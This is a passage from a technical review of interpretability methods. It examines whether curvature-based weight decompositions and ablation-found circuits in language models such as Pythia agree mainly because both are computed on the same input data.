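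Zero-ablation corresponds to $g=-1$, which is not small, so its agreement with the gain Fisher has to be measured. In Pythia-1B the two agreed very closely, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.98 across training. This suggests that the quadratic approximation remains useful well beyond small changes.

The Fisher trace is less closely related to ablation than the gain Fisher is, because it sums the effects of moving every weight in the component instead of following one direction. But the trace and the ablation effect both weight a change in the component's output by how strongly later layers respond to it, so both rise when that response gets stronger. The response is a real property of the network on those inputs, but because both measures depend on it, they are not independent evidence.

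The two methods can also agree that a component is unimportant when it isn't. Ji and colleagues give the example $f(a,b) = a + b - ab$ with both parameters at 1. Changing either one alone, even to zero, leaves the output at 1, so each has zero curvature and no ablation effect. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. The methods agree here because they test backup components one at a time, and changing the inputs would not reveal this.

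### What happens to the LLC when the data change

The LLC might seem safer than the Fisher matrix, because it counts constrained directions without regard to how steep they are. Ji and colleagues give a condition under which it survives a change of distribution exactly. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two distributions of inputs, and suppose that $Q$ never makes an input more than $B$ times as likely as $P$ does, or less than $b$ times as likely, with $b>0$. The KL divergence on each input is never negative, so the average losses satisfy

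$$b\,K_P \le K_Q \le B\,K_P.$$

The region where $K_Q$ is below $\epsilon$ then lies between two regions where $K_P$ is below a constant multiple of $\epsilon$. These constants do not affect the exponent in the limit, so the two LLCs are equal.

The condition fails if one dataset contains a kind of input that the other never does. For example, synthetic bracket strings contain no English words, so the condition doesn't cover a move from those strings to ordinary text. Ji and colleagues warn that two datasets can share a formal language and still not meet the condition. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the LLC may also be preserved under other changes, but guaranteeing that would require a different argument.

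Researchers also never measure the limit itself. For a quadratic loss whose curvature matrix has eigenvalues $\mu_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{k\mu_i}{1+k\mu_i},$$

where $k$ combines how strongly the sampling favours low loss with how far it lets the weights move. Only when $k$ is very large does every constrained direction count as one half. For one row of the four-input model, the true LLC is 2 whether the inputs are correlated or not, since all four directions matter in both cases. The estimates differ:

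| $k$ | Correlated inputs | Uncorrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

The same formula explains how an LLC estimate can match ablation effects when the true LLC does not. In another example from Ji and colleagues, a single parameter with trained value 1 sets the output to $s\theta$, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The LLC is 1/2 for every positive $s$, but setting the parameter to zero has an effect of $s^2/2$, which can take any positive value. The estimate is $\tfrac12 ks^2/(1+ks^2)$. If $ks^2$ is small, this is almost exactly $k$ times the ablation effect, so the estimate and the ablation effect would rank components with different $s$ in the same order. The scale $s$ might come from the weights or from the size of the input.

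Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of all 144 components of Pythia-1B at a setting equivalent to $k=10$ (in units of each weight tensor's typical size). They found that up to about that value, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace in the median component. Their comparison of LLC estimates with ablation is therefore largely a comparison of Fisher traces with ablation, and it is sensitive to the inputs because the trace is.

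### When shared inputs hide a role

Shared inputs can lower agreement as well as raise it. Ji and colleagues describe a component whose output is

$$h(t,x) = a\,m(t) + b\,g(x),$$

where $m(t)$ depends only on the position $t$ in the text and $g(x)$ responds to some feature of the context. On a synthetic dataset the feature never occurs, so $g(x)=0$. Changing $a$ still alters the output, and the component has an LLC of 1/2. Mean ablation, however, replaces the output at each position with its average at that position, which on this dataset is the output itself. The ablation has no effect. Curvature marks the component as constrained and the intervention finds nothing, although both use the same inputs.

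On richer text the feature does occur and averages to zero at each position, so mean ablation removes $b\,g(x)$ and has an average effect of $\tfrac12 b^2\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]$. If $b=2$ and the feature has variance 1, the effect is 2.

Ji and colleagues offer this as a case in which researchers could use curvature on simple data to find a component whose role only shows up on richer data. The case also complicates the use of crossed inputs. Curvature on the synthetic data and ablation on the richer text would both select the component, but the curvature comes from its position signal, while the ablation effect comes from its response to context. The loss on the synthetic data is completely flat in $b$, the parameter that controls that response.

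## Published comparisons of weight-space components with known mechanisms

Shared inputs can make weight groups and circuits agree, but they may not explain the agreement researchers have reported. To test a weight-based method, researchers need a network whose mechanisms they already know. They have used toy models trained on tasks they designed, and small language models whose attention heads they had classified by other means. Several of the methods don't use a curvature matrix, so their results apply to curvature-defined groups only by analogy.

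### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

Chrisman and colleagues call the gradient-based method mentioned earlier Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D). For each input $x_i$ they choose another input at random and treat the model's output on it as a fixed reference $y_r$. They then compute

$$\nabla_W D\big(f(x_i,W),\,y_r\big),$$

where $f(x,W)$ is the output of a model with weights $W$ and $D$ measures the distance between two outputs. This gradient lists how strongly each weight would move the output towards or away from the reference. The researchers also considered using a uniform output or the average output as the reference. They thought a uniform one would favour unusually high or low outputs, and that an average could hide correlations between outputs.

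They then learn two matrices. $V^{in}$ turns a gradient into a short list of coefficients, one for each candidate weight direction, and $V^{out}$ turns the coefficients back into a gradient. Between these steps, they keep only the largest tenth of the coefficients in a batch. Training minimises the difference between the original and rebuilt gradients, relative to the size of the original. Each column of $V^{out}$ is a direction in weight space, which they call a subnetwork.

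Averaging the outer products of these gradients would give a matrix built much like the Fisher, with another input's output in place of the label. L3D never forms this matrix, but the analogy with curvature is fairly close. Chrisman and colleagues mention an earlier method by Matena and Raffel that would be closer still, because it decomposes a Fisher matrix for each example.

They tested L3D on four toy models in which only a few inputs are active at a time. In the table, "error" is the share of the gradients' size that the rebuilt gradients miss.

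| Toy model | What the network learns | Expected parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | to copy 5 inputs through 2 hidden units | one per input | one subnetwork per input, 19% error |
| Circuit superposition | 10 linear combinations of 10 inputs | one per input | one subnetwork per input, 6.4% error |
| Higher-rank circuits | linear combinations of 30 inputs, active in groups of five | one per group | one subnetwork per group, plus unused ones |
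| Squares | to square each of 5 inputs | one per input | one subnetwork per input, 32% error |

A network in superposition represents more features than it has hidden units, so the representations overlap. In the superposition model, each subnetwork encoded its input in a direction almost parallel to the one in the trained network. In the circuit superposition model, the researchers also read the coefficients of the linear combinations off the subnetworks, and these matched the true coefficients with an $r^2$ of 0.92. The researchers attribute much of the 32% error in the last model to a setting that allowed less than one subnetwork per example on average.

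They also tested whether moving the weights along one subnetwork affects only the relevant examples. They replaced $W$ with $W+\delta v$, where $v$ is a subnetwork and $\delta$ a step size, and measured how the outputs changed on 1,000 inputs. In the superposition model, moving along the subnetwork for input 1 mainly changed the outputs on examples where that input was active, with a small effect on inputs whose representations overlapped with that of input 1. A large enough step turned the computation off completely. In the model that squares its inputs, large steps also began to change the outputs on other examples, but much less than on the relevant ones.

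### When input features and mechanisms coincide

These decompositions used inputs from each toy model's own training distribution. In all four models, the expected parts also match a pattern in those inputs, so a method that only detected which inputs are active together would find the right number of parts and assign the right inputs to each.

A single linear layer shows how this can happen in L3D. If the output is $Wx$ and $D$ is squared distance, the gradient is

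$$2\,(Wx-y_r)\,x^\top.$$

When only input $j$ is active, every column of the gradient matrix except column $j$ is zero. If the reference output is also zero, as it often is when inputs are rarely active, column $j$ equals $2x_j^2W_j$, where $W_j$ is the corresponding column of the weights. The gradients are therefore already separated by input before L3D runs, for random weights as well as trained ones.

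The result of moving the weights along a subnetwork partly follows from the same fact. Changing only the weights on input 1 can't affect an example in which input 1 is zero, whatever the network has learned. The actual subnetworks also include output-side weights, and changing those can affect other examples, so the result isn't fully guaranteed.

The inputs are a harder explanation to defend for the recovery of the coefficients in the circuit superposition model, because the researchers drew the coefficients at random and the inputs carry no information about them. The $r^2$ of 0.92 therefore shows that the subnetworks contain information about the task. It doesn't show where the division into ten parts came from, since sorting the weights by input in the single-layer example would recover the coefficients just as well.

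The model with groups of five inputs is the clearest case of data determining the expected answer. Its task is linear, like the previous model's, so each of the 30 inputs contributes separately to the output. The inputs form groups because the researchers filtered the data so that all five in a group were always active or inactive together. With the same trained weights but independently active inputs, L3D might well find 30 parts instead of six. Training on grouped inputs may also have built the groups into the weights, but a decomposition on grouped inputs can't show whether it did. Rank-1 subnetworks also reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as subnetworks of rank 5, the rank the researchers had expected.

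To separate the two explanations, a toy model would need mechanisms that group inputs differently from how the inputs occur together in the data. For example, inputs could occur in the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}, while one hidden unit adds inputs 1 and 3 and another adds inputs 2 and 4. A method that follows the data would return {1,2} and {3,4}, whereas one that follows the model's connections would return {1,3} and {2,4}.

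One published toy task comes closer to this. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) reports that earlier work used a related method to find induction heads in a transformer that had learned only to continue repeated patterns. Such a transformer uses the same mechanism for every token, so sorting examples by token wouldn't reveal it. In this mechanism, an earlier head looks at the previous token and a later head copies. Both steps run on every repeated pattern, so no way of sorting the examples can separate them.

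There are no known mechanisms to compare with L3D's results on real networks. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories and one block of an image classifier into 100 subnetworks each, with errors of 40% and 23% respectively. They interpreted each subnetwork by the examples it affected most. One affected the prediction of "a" after "Once upon", and another the prediction of "you" after "Thank". These subnetworks may be real mechanisms, but the phrases are also among the most common in such stories, and frequent phrases produce many similar gradients.

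### Decomposition by attribution and ablation

As Chrisman and colleagues summarise it, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each simpler than the whole network. For any input, the few components with the highest attributions (estimates of how much each affects the output) must be enough to reproduce what the network does. The method dates from 2025 and doesn't use curvature.

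Braun and colleagues, whose work the interpretability company Goodfire published, use ablation instead. They applied their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights that had learned from the Pile. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where each product $u_cv_c^\top$ is a very simple matrix called a subcomponent and $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. A second network predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every position in the text. An importance of 0 means that one should be able to remove the subcomponent there without changing the output, while 1 means that one should not be able to.

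VPD tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, then comparing the altered model's outputs with the original ones. Some of these numbers are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the outputs as much as possible. This is stricter than removing components one at a time. For the two backup parameters in the earlier example $f(a,b)=a+b-ab$, VPD can't give both an importance of 0, because the optimiser could then remove them together.

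The way VPD divides weights into parts depends on the dataset. Braun and colleagues explain that such methods rest on the idea that parameters that different examples repeatedly use together may belong to the same mechanism. VPD therefore rewards low importance on each example, and adds a penalty that encourages it to split subcomponents so that each matters on as few examples as possible. If two mechanisms always operate on the same examples, their importance provides no basis for separating them. If a mechanism isn't needed on any example, VPD can remove it everywhere without changing the predictions. Its weights must still appear somewhere in the sum of the parts, but the predictions don't constrain how VPD divides them.

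Choosing ablations adversarially doesn't remove this dependence, because the search changes what is removed but not the text. If a researcher compares VPD's subcomponents with a circuit found by ablation on the same text, both results depend on which components the model uses on that text. Their agreement could therefore reflect the choice of text, even though neither method computes curvature.

Braun and colleagues mainly compare VPD with transcoders, activation-based methods that replace a layer with a simpler function. They report that VPD has a better trade-off between using few parts and reproducing the output, similar interpretability, and less splitting of one feature into several. This comparison measures the quality of each decomposition, not whether the two methods find the same mechanism. Braun and colleagues also edited the weights to change how the model predicts emoticons, which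 is a causal test of whether the parts are useful.

### Attention heads and the refined LLC

Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they estimate the LLC of single heads in a language model and compare it with what the heads do. Their model has two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. If $v$ stands for one head's weights, $u^*$ for the other weights and $q'$ for a dataset, the estimate is

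$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\ell_{q'}(u^*,v)\big]-\ell_{q'}(u^*,v^*)\right).$$

Here $\ell_{q'}$ is the average loss on that dataset, and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling of $v$ favours low loss. The dataset determines both which values of $v$ are likely and how much loss they cause. The researchers call the LLC weight-refined when only some of the weights vary, and data-refined when $q'$ is not the pretraining distribution.

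The researchers mean-ablated each head to find out what it does. For each one, they collected the 1,000 tokens in 100,000 samples of training text whose predictions worsened most, and checked which kinds of pattern those tokens belonged to. They also looked at where the heads attend. They identified two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and 11 "multigram" heads, which mostly predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. Some labels are rough. The program that sorted the tokens recognised 98% of those for one bracket-matching head but only 23.4% for another, which the researchers classified partly by reading examples.

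A clustering algorithm then grouped the heads by how their weight-refined LLC changed during training, and the groups matched these types. The clustering and the head types both used the pretraining distribution, so the comparison has matched inputs. The model also has few heads, so an algorithm that randomly split the eight heads of the second layer into a pair and a group of six would isolate the two induction heads one time in 28.

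Using whole training curves provides some control. The distribution of inputs was the same at every checkpoint, so the inputs alone can't explain why one head's LLC rises or falls thousands of steps before another's. The weights must have changed, though the change might have been in how strongly the inputs drive the head rather than in the mechanism the researchers have in mind. Wang and colleagues say they couldn't have clustered the heads confidently from the end of training alone.

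The match was weaker when they repeated the analysis with the trace of each head's Hessian instead of the LLC. The groups in the second layer became ambiguous. One induction head's curve could plausibly have belonged with those of the multigram heads, and the other induction head stood out only because its curve peaked later. The traces on code were too noisy to interpret.

Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test by changing the dataset. Code contains many repeated names and phrases, so they expected induction heads to have a higher LLC on code than on the pretraining distribution, and heads for sequences that are rare in code to have a lower one. Both predictions were correct. They measured these LLCs on code, while the ablations that supported the split between the two induction heads, described earlier, used ordinary training text, so the two methods had different inputs. However,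 the ablation evidence comes from selected passages, and the training text may itself include code.

They also used crossed inputs to find a circuit that no one had described before. They estimated each head's LLC on a distribution defined by the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can only learn fairly simple sequences. Partway through training, these estimates fell relative to those on the pretraining distribution, especially for the multigram heads in the first layer. This suggested that those heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to supporting heads in the second layer.

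To test that idea, the researchers used synthetic sentences with brackets. They removed only the influence of the first-layer multigram heads on a bracket-matching head in the second layer. On nested brackets, this began to increase the loss at about the point in training expected from the LLC. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. A third measure, K-composition, supports the same conclusion. It compares the weights one head uses to write to the residual stream with the weights a later head uses to read from it, so it needs no inputs. K-composition scores between the two sets of multigram heads rose over the same period.

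This is the study's strongest evidence against an explanation based on shared inputs, because the three measurements use different text or none. But it is a case study of a few heads, and Wang and colleagues didn't calculate an agreement score across all heads with crossed inputs, or compare the result with what untrained heads would give.

### Susceptibilities

Estimating an LLC for each dataset takes a lot of compute, and the differences between datasets may be small. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead measure how a head's LLC changes in response to a slight shift in the data distribution. They call this a susceptibility, after the physical quantity that measures how a material responds to a magnetic field.

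Suppose that a share $h$ of the data comes from a new distribution. Let $\phi_C$ be the increase in loss when only the weights of component $C$ move, and let $\Delta L$ be the difference between the loss on the new and original data. In their definition,

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ \Delta L\big),$$

where the average and the covariance are over weight settings near the trained ones. The second form means that one can estimate the response without sampling again for each new dataset.

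The same calculation works for a single token in its context. If changes to a head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on that token, the standardised susceptibility is negative and the head probably helps predict the token. Baker and colleagues call this expression. If those changes tend to lower the loss on the token, the susceptibility is positive and the head probably works against the prediction, which they call suppression.

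Susceptibilities are closely related to curvature. Near a minimum, suppose the sampled changes to a head's weights are Gaussian with covariance $S$. Then the part of the covariance that depends on the token is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,\ell_{xy}) \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H\,S\,H_{xy}\,S\big),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss for that head and $H_{xy}$ is the Hessian of the loss on the one token. The covariance is large if the weight directions that matter for the token are also the ones that matter across the dataset. Both matrices depend on inputs, so the concerns about the Hessian in the previous section carry over.

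Baker and colleagues studied the same language model as Wang and colleagues. They calculated susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, mostly parts of the Pile such as patents and legal opinions. They then applied PCA to the heads of each layer separately. The main component had a similar value on every head and explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. It mostly distinguished the starts of words from their ends.

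The next component separated the known induction circuit from the other 11 heads, with positive values for the two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and the current-token head, and negative values for the rest. Among the tokens, it separated repeated patterns from word endings. It explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second. A third, smaller component had positive values for five heads, including the three known bracket-matching heads, although Baker and colleagues consider that match less clear.

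PCA itself accounts for some of this structure. Its components are perpendicular, so if one has the same sign on every head, the next must have both signs. Some division of the heads was therefore inevitable, and only which heads fell on each side counts as evidence. The estimator may also have contributed to the main component. Each head's value includes a term for how the loss on the token changes when all the network's weights move, and this term differs between heads only in scale.

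Baker and colleagues ran three checks that bear on shared data:

- They repeated the PCA on ten independent draws of tokens. The results varied little, so the split doesn't depend on one unusual sample. This leaves open whether it depends on the distributions they drew from.
- They trained three more models on the same data with different random seeds. The induction heads ended up in different places, such as the first head of the second layer in one model and the seventh in another, and the same component identified the circuit each time.
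- For two heads on two datasets, they compared the susceptibility of each token with the change in its loss after zero-ablation. The correlation was negligible.

Comparing different seeds is the most informative check because the data stay the same while the network changes. The text alone couldn't explain why the first head matters in one model and the seventh in another, so the network's weights must play some part. But drive could still explain the agreement, because it depends on both the weights and the inputs. In each model, the induction heads might respond most strongly to repeated text, which would lead both methods to select them.

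The low correlation with ablation makes a simple version of that explanation less likely. If both methods measured only how strongly each token drives a head, the same tokens should stand out in both. But the check covers two of the 16 heads, and the sign of a susceptibility depends on the overall loss, which is not true of an ablation effect. Baker and colleagues do not report a separate baseline from an untrained network or a control with shuffled labels.

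### Data dependence as the signal

Wang, Baker and their colleagues would object to calling the influence of data a confound, because they start from the hypothesis that structure in a model reflects structure in its data. Wang and colleagues describe a correspondence between patterns in the data, the geometry of the loss, the stages of training, and the computations in the finished model. In their account, the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape shapes training, and training produces the mechanism. Researchers should therefore look for changes in geometry when the data change.

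Baker and colleagues borrow a definition from physics, in which internal structure is whatever causes the pattern of a system's responses to outside influences. Physicists study a magnet by applying fields to it, and they don't treat the field as a confound. On this view, it is a mistake to ask for a weight group that doesn't depend on the data.

This argument is right about the training data and about experiments in which the researcher varies the data and observes the response. When the LLC of an induction head rises on code, one could attribute the rise to the inputs, because code contains more repetition and the weights haven't changed. One could equally say that the rise shows what the head is for. Both descriptions are accurate, and they are compatible as long as the claim is that the head responds to repetition.

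However, the argument depends on varying the data, which a comparison with matched inputs doesn't do. Baker and colleagues point out that the susceptibility is zero by definition if the new distribution is the same as the original one. Researchers who calculate curvature and ablation effects once, on the same text, and report a correlation haven't measured any dependence on data, so they can't use the idea that such dependence is informative to support their result.

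The shared-data objection applies when researchers present agreement as independent confirmation. If repeated text raises both a head's LLC and its ablation effect, the two results are evidence that the head responds to repeated text, but not that it implements a particular algorithm.

Baker and colleagues' own theory shows how the choice of data can limit what one finds. They describe the data as a combination of basic patterns, and write the table of susceptibilities as a product:

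$$X = C\,P.$$

Each row of $C$ records how much of each pattern a dataset adds or removes, and each column of $P$ records how one head responds to the patterns. Only $P$ describes the network. $X$ can't contain more independent patterns than $C$, so a table with only a few strong components might reflect a narrow choice of datasets rather than a simple network. If two patterns always rise and fall together in those datasets, $X$ can't be used to separate the heads' responses to them.

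The factorisation is exact only for shifts that change which token follows a context but not how common each context is. Moving from general text to code or legal opinions changes both. The factorisation still makes the disagreement more precise. Researchers who treat data dependence as signal want to learn $P$, and they can do so only to the extent that the datasets in $C$ vary independently of one another.

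## Experiments that change the inputs: fresh samples and different distributions

A researcher who finds agreement on one dataset can repeat the comparison on new examples from the same distribution to test whether the result depended on the particular sample. A more serious worry is that the result depended on the kind of data, which can be tested with examples from a different distribution.

### What a fresh sample removes

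Suppose a language model has a head that matters only when the text contains a semicolon. Samples of 1,000 tokens normally contain two semicolons, but one sample happens to contain five. On that sample, the head's average curvature and average ablation effect will both be about two and a half times their usual values, so the two scores agree partly because they were computed on the same unusual text. A fresh sample would have its own chance variation. But if the dataset consists of computer code, every sample will contain many semicolons, and both scores will be high on all of them.

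More generally, let $c_i(S)$ be the curvature score of component $i$ on a sample $S$, and $a_i(S)$ its ablation effect. Each is the value for the whole distribution $P$ plus a sampling error:

$$c_i(S) = c_i(P) + e_i(S), \qquad a_i(S) = a_i(P) + f_i(S).$$

If the errors average to zero over samples, the expected covariance of the two scores across components is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(c(P),\,a(P)\big) + \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(e(S),\,f(S)\big)\big].$$

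The covariance of the errors comes from using one sample for both measurements, and it shrinks roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples. The covariance of $c(P)$ and $a(P)$ contains no sampling error, but it still depends on $P$. In the four-input model described earlier, all of the agreement came from this second covariance, so a fresh sample left the agreement unchanged.

To remove the covariance between the errors in the two measurements, a researcher has to compute curvature on one sample and ablation effects on another. If both measurements are repeated on the same new sample, they share that sample's errors, so the repeat only shows that the original score was typical. With large samples, the difference between the two procedures hardly matters.

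Neither procedure changes $P$; only a distribution shift does. Both measurements can be taken on the new distribution or, with crossed inputs, just one of them.

### A fresh batch of brackets in Pythia-1B

The Pythia-1B study by Ji and colleagues includes both a fresh sample and a distribution shift. Pythia's developers released 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ji and colleagues used six to choose their settings and calculated their statistics from the other 148. At every checkpoint, they estimated the Fisher trace of each of the 144 components on 128 synthetic strings, counting only the 5,475 positions where the next token is a closing bracket. They also zero-ablated each component on the same positions. They had already found the bracket circuit without using curvature.

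The final model is only moderately good at the task. It gives the correct closing bracket the highest probability of any next token at 59.5% of positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too. Among just the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

For the fresh sample, the researchers generated another 128 strings and drew new random directions in weight space, so the two sets of measurements shared only the model. They repeated the analysis for 33 components, the 26 in the circuit and seven others chosen at random. The Fisher trace followed almost the same course through training on both batches, with a rank correlation of 0.997. The correlation between changes in a component's trace and changes in its ablation effect was 0.55 on both batches.

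The figure of 0.997 comes from an easy test. The trace of a typical component fell by a factor of about nine during training and rose again late, and any two reasonable samples would show a change that large. The repeated 0.55 is a harder test because it concerns small changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Together, the results make it unlikely that sampling noise produced much of the agreement. But the same program generated both batches with the same settings, so any property of these strings that raises both scores is present in both batches.

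Ji and colleagues also tested pairs of components on three fresh batches. For each pair, they measured how far the effect of removing both components differed from what the separate effects and a linear model of the response predicted. They compared this with a local measure of how much changing one component's output alters the model's response to changing the other's. For 43 pairs from the circuit, the median correlation through training was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 on the three batches, against about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. These correlations are weak, but the researchers had controlled for the Fisher matrix, which should remove the simplest effects of drive. Again, all the batches came from one distribution.

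### Components that change together during training

Comparing changes over time introduces another possible cause of agreement. A network's components all change during training, and they may change together for reasons that have little to do with what each one does.

For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated the change in Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in ablation effect, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the component's weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. They then deliberately mismatched the curves, comparing each component's curvature with the whole model's median ablation curve or with another component's. They did the same for the gain Fisher and for an LLC estimate at a setting where it mostly counts constrained directions instead of adding up their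 steepness.

| Curvature measure | Own ablation effect | Median ablation effect of all components | Random other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| LLC estimate as a count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Changes in a component's Fisher trace correlate only slightly better with its own ablation effect than with the median effect across the whole model, so most of the 0.51 correlation reflects a trend that the components share. Some of it is specific to individual components, since for 82% of them the Fisher trace matches their own ablation curve better than it typically matches another component's. The correlation with a random component's curve is lower than with the median, probably because a single curve is noisier than a median of 144.

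The gain Fisher is specific to its component, but, as explained earlier, it agrees with ablation almost by definition. Adding the gain Fisher to the controls reduced the Fisher trace's correlation with ablation from 0.51 to 0.07, so the gain Fisher already captured most of what the trace shared with the ablation effect.

The count of directions is specific too, and it isn't nearly identical to ablation. But it is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than these properties suggest, because its correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the bracket circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components became more important by producing larger effects along directions that the data already constrained. This increases the trace but not the count.

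They also investigated why the trace changes. They built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one, then divided each change in a component's trace among three sets of weights. The component's own weights accounted for 21%, the weights that determine its input for 35%, and weights outside the component that affect how the model responds to its output, mostly in later layers, for 44%. The late rise in the trace came from the input, while changes to the component's own weights would have lowered it.

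The drive on a component can therefore change during training and raise both its curvature and its ablation effect, even if the component has learned nothing new. A fresh batch can't remove this source of agreement.

### From synthetic strings to ordinary text

To shift the distribution, Ji and colleagues used ordinary text containing brackets. They estimated the LLC of all 144 components in the final model on synthetic strings and on this text, and zero-ablated the components on the same positions each time. These LLC estimates are close to rescaled Fisher traces, as explained earlier. The component rankings by LLC and by Fisher trace are almost identical on both kinds of input, with correlations of 0.997 and 0.999.

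| | Synthetic strings | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Closing-bracket positions | 5,493 | 177 |
| LLC and zero-ablation, all components | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| LLC and zero-ablation, attention heads only | 0.51 | −0.18 |
| LLC and mean ablation, all components | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| LLC and zero-ablation, weights not rescaled | 0.86 | 0.56 |

On ordinary text, most of the agreement disappears. The correlation among attention heads is slightly negative, so the small positive correlation that remains overall must come from the MLPs or from differences between MLPs and heads. An MLP in this model has 16 times as many weights as a head, and a size difference like that can produce some agreement on any inputs.

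Within each column, both measurements were made on the same text. If that were enough to produce a high score, the score on ordinary text should have been high too. The drop is therefore evidence against the strongest version of the shared-data objection, that matched inputs guarantee agreement. It doesn't show how much of the 0.64 came from the inputs, because the synthetic strings could influence the score more than ordinary text does. They are all alike and contain little besides brackets, so a component that responds strongly to brackets will be active almost everywhere in them.

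The sample of ordinary text has only about a thirtieth of the positions, so the estimates are much noisier, and a different selection of passages might give a different correlation. But noise in the inputs doesn't obviously explain the low value, because the two measurements used the same 177 positions, and shared errors would usually raise their agreement.

The correlations depended heavily on the units in which the researchers measured changes to the weights. In their main analysis, they moved each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they instead moved every weight by the same absolute amount on average, the correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. The ablation effects were the same in both analyses, so only the curvature scores changed. The change of units also altered the overall size of the perturbations, so it is hard to say exactly what caused the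 improvement.

No theory establishes which units are right. Agreement nearly vanishes on ordinary text with one choice of units, while about two thirds of it remains with the other. The two analyses support the conclusion that agreement was lower on ordinary text, but not any particular estimate of how much the synthetic strings had contributed. A researcher could also get a high score without changing the data or the model by trying several units and reporting the best one.

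Ji and colleagues shrank each component's output by only 1%, because removing a whole component might be too drastic to match a local measure like curvature. The correlation on ordinary text was 0.19, almost as low as for complete removal, so the size of the intervention doesn't explain the low correlation.

The ranking of components by LLC estimate had a correlation of 0.61 across the two kinds of input, and the ranking by zero-ablation effect had a correlation of 0.67. Each ranking therefore changed noticeably between inputs, but not completely. The study doesn't report a crossed correlation, such as the one between LLC estimates on synthetic strings and ablation effects on ordinary text. The published values for the other four correlations only narrow it to between about −0.14 and 0.88.

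### A stable ranking from a sampler that is mostly noise

A result from the same study shows why the measure that changes least when the data change is not always the best choice.

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the usual way to draw weight settings for an LLC estimate. At each step it moves the weights slightly down the gradient of the loss, pulls them slightly back towards their trained values and adds random noise. Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on every component at 12 checkpoints, with synthetic strings and with ordinary text. The median correlation between the two component rankings was 0.89, compared with 0.35 for zero-ablation. Among attention heads the gap was wider, at 0.88 against 0.27. The 0.35 is lower than the 0.67 above because it covers 12 checkpoints and uses the change in preference for the right bracket instead of the KL divergence.

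These figures alone don't show that SGLD found properties of the components that hold on any text. The researchers examined the draws in detail for five components and the full model, and found that the gradient of the loss was typically about a hundred-thousandth as large as the noise. By the end of a run, the noise had moved the weights by nearly five times their typical size. In the final checkpoint, this raised the full model's loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give.

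The estimates therefore depend mainly on how much randomly destroying a component damages the model. Noise of a given size does more harm to a component with small weights, whatever the text, which could explain much of the stability. The gradient had some effect, since the loss reached 11.6 when they left it out. They also tried the standard settings from a widely used SGLD program, which make the gradient stronger. None of the 48 runs stayed in the region where the model's predictions are nearly unchanged.

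A measure can be stable across distributions because it captures a lasting property of the network or because it barely depends on the data. For example, ranking components by their number of weights would give the same result on every dataset but reveal nothing about how the network handles brackets. Stability is therefore useful evidence only if we already have reason to think the measure is sensitive to what the network computes.

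### How much circuits change with the inputs

Low overlap between a weight group and a circuit may occur because the circuit is unstable. Before interpreting a drop in agreement, we therefore need to know how much circuits change when researchers rediscover them on new data.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Each prompt contains six words, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the sixth. The task stays the same across conditions, but the researchers drew the words from four bands based on how common they are in the Pile. A fifth condition mixed the bands in natural proportions. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands.

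They found the circuits with ACDC, a program that tests each connection between components in turn. It replaces the activation sent along the connection with one from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than a threshold. They ran it on three independent samples for each condition and model, which produced 75 circuits. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between the sets of connections.

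| Model | Fresh sample, same band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Switching to another word-frequency band lowered the overlap between circuits in every model, and the differences are statistically significant. But drawing a fresh sample from the same band changed the circuits far more than the additional switch of band did. A researcher who compared only one circuit per band would see an overlap of 0.47 in Pythia-1B and might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently, even though circuits from two samples of equally common words overlap almost as little.

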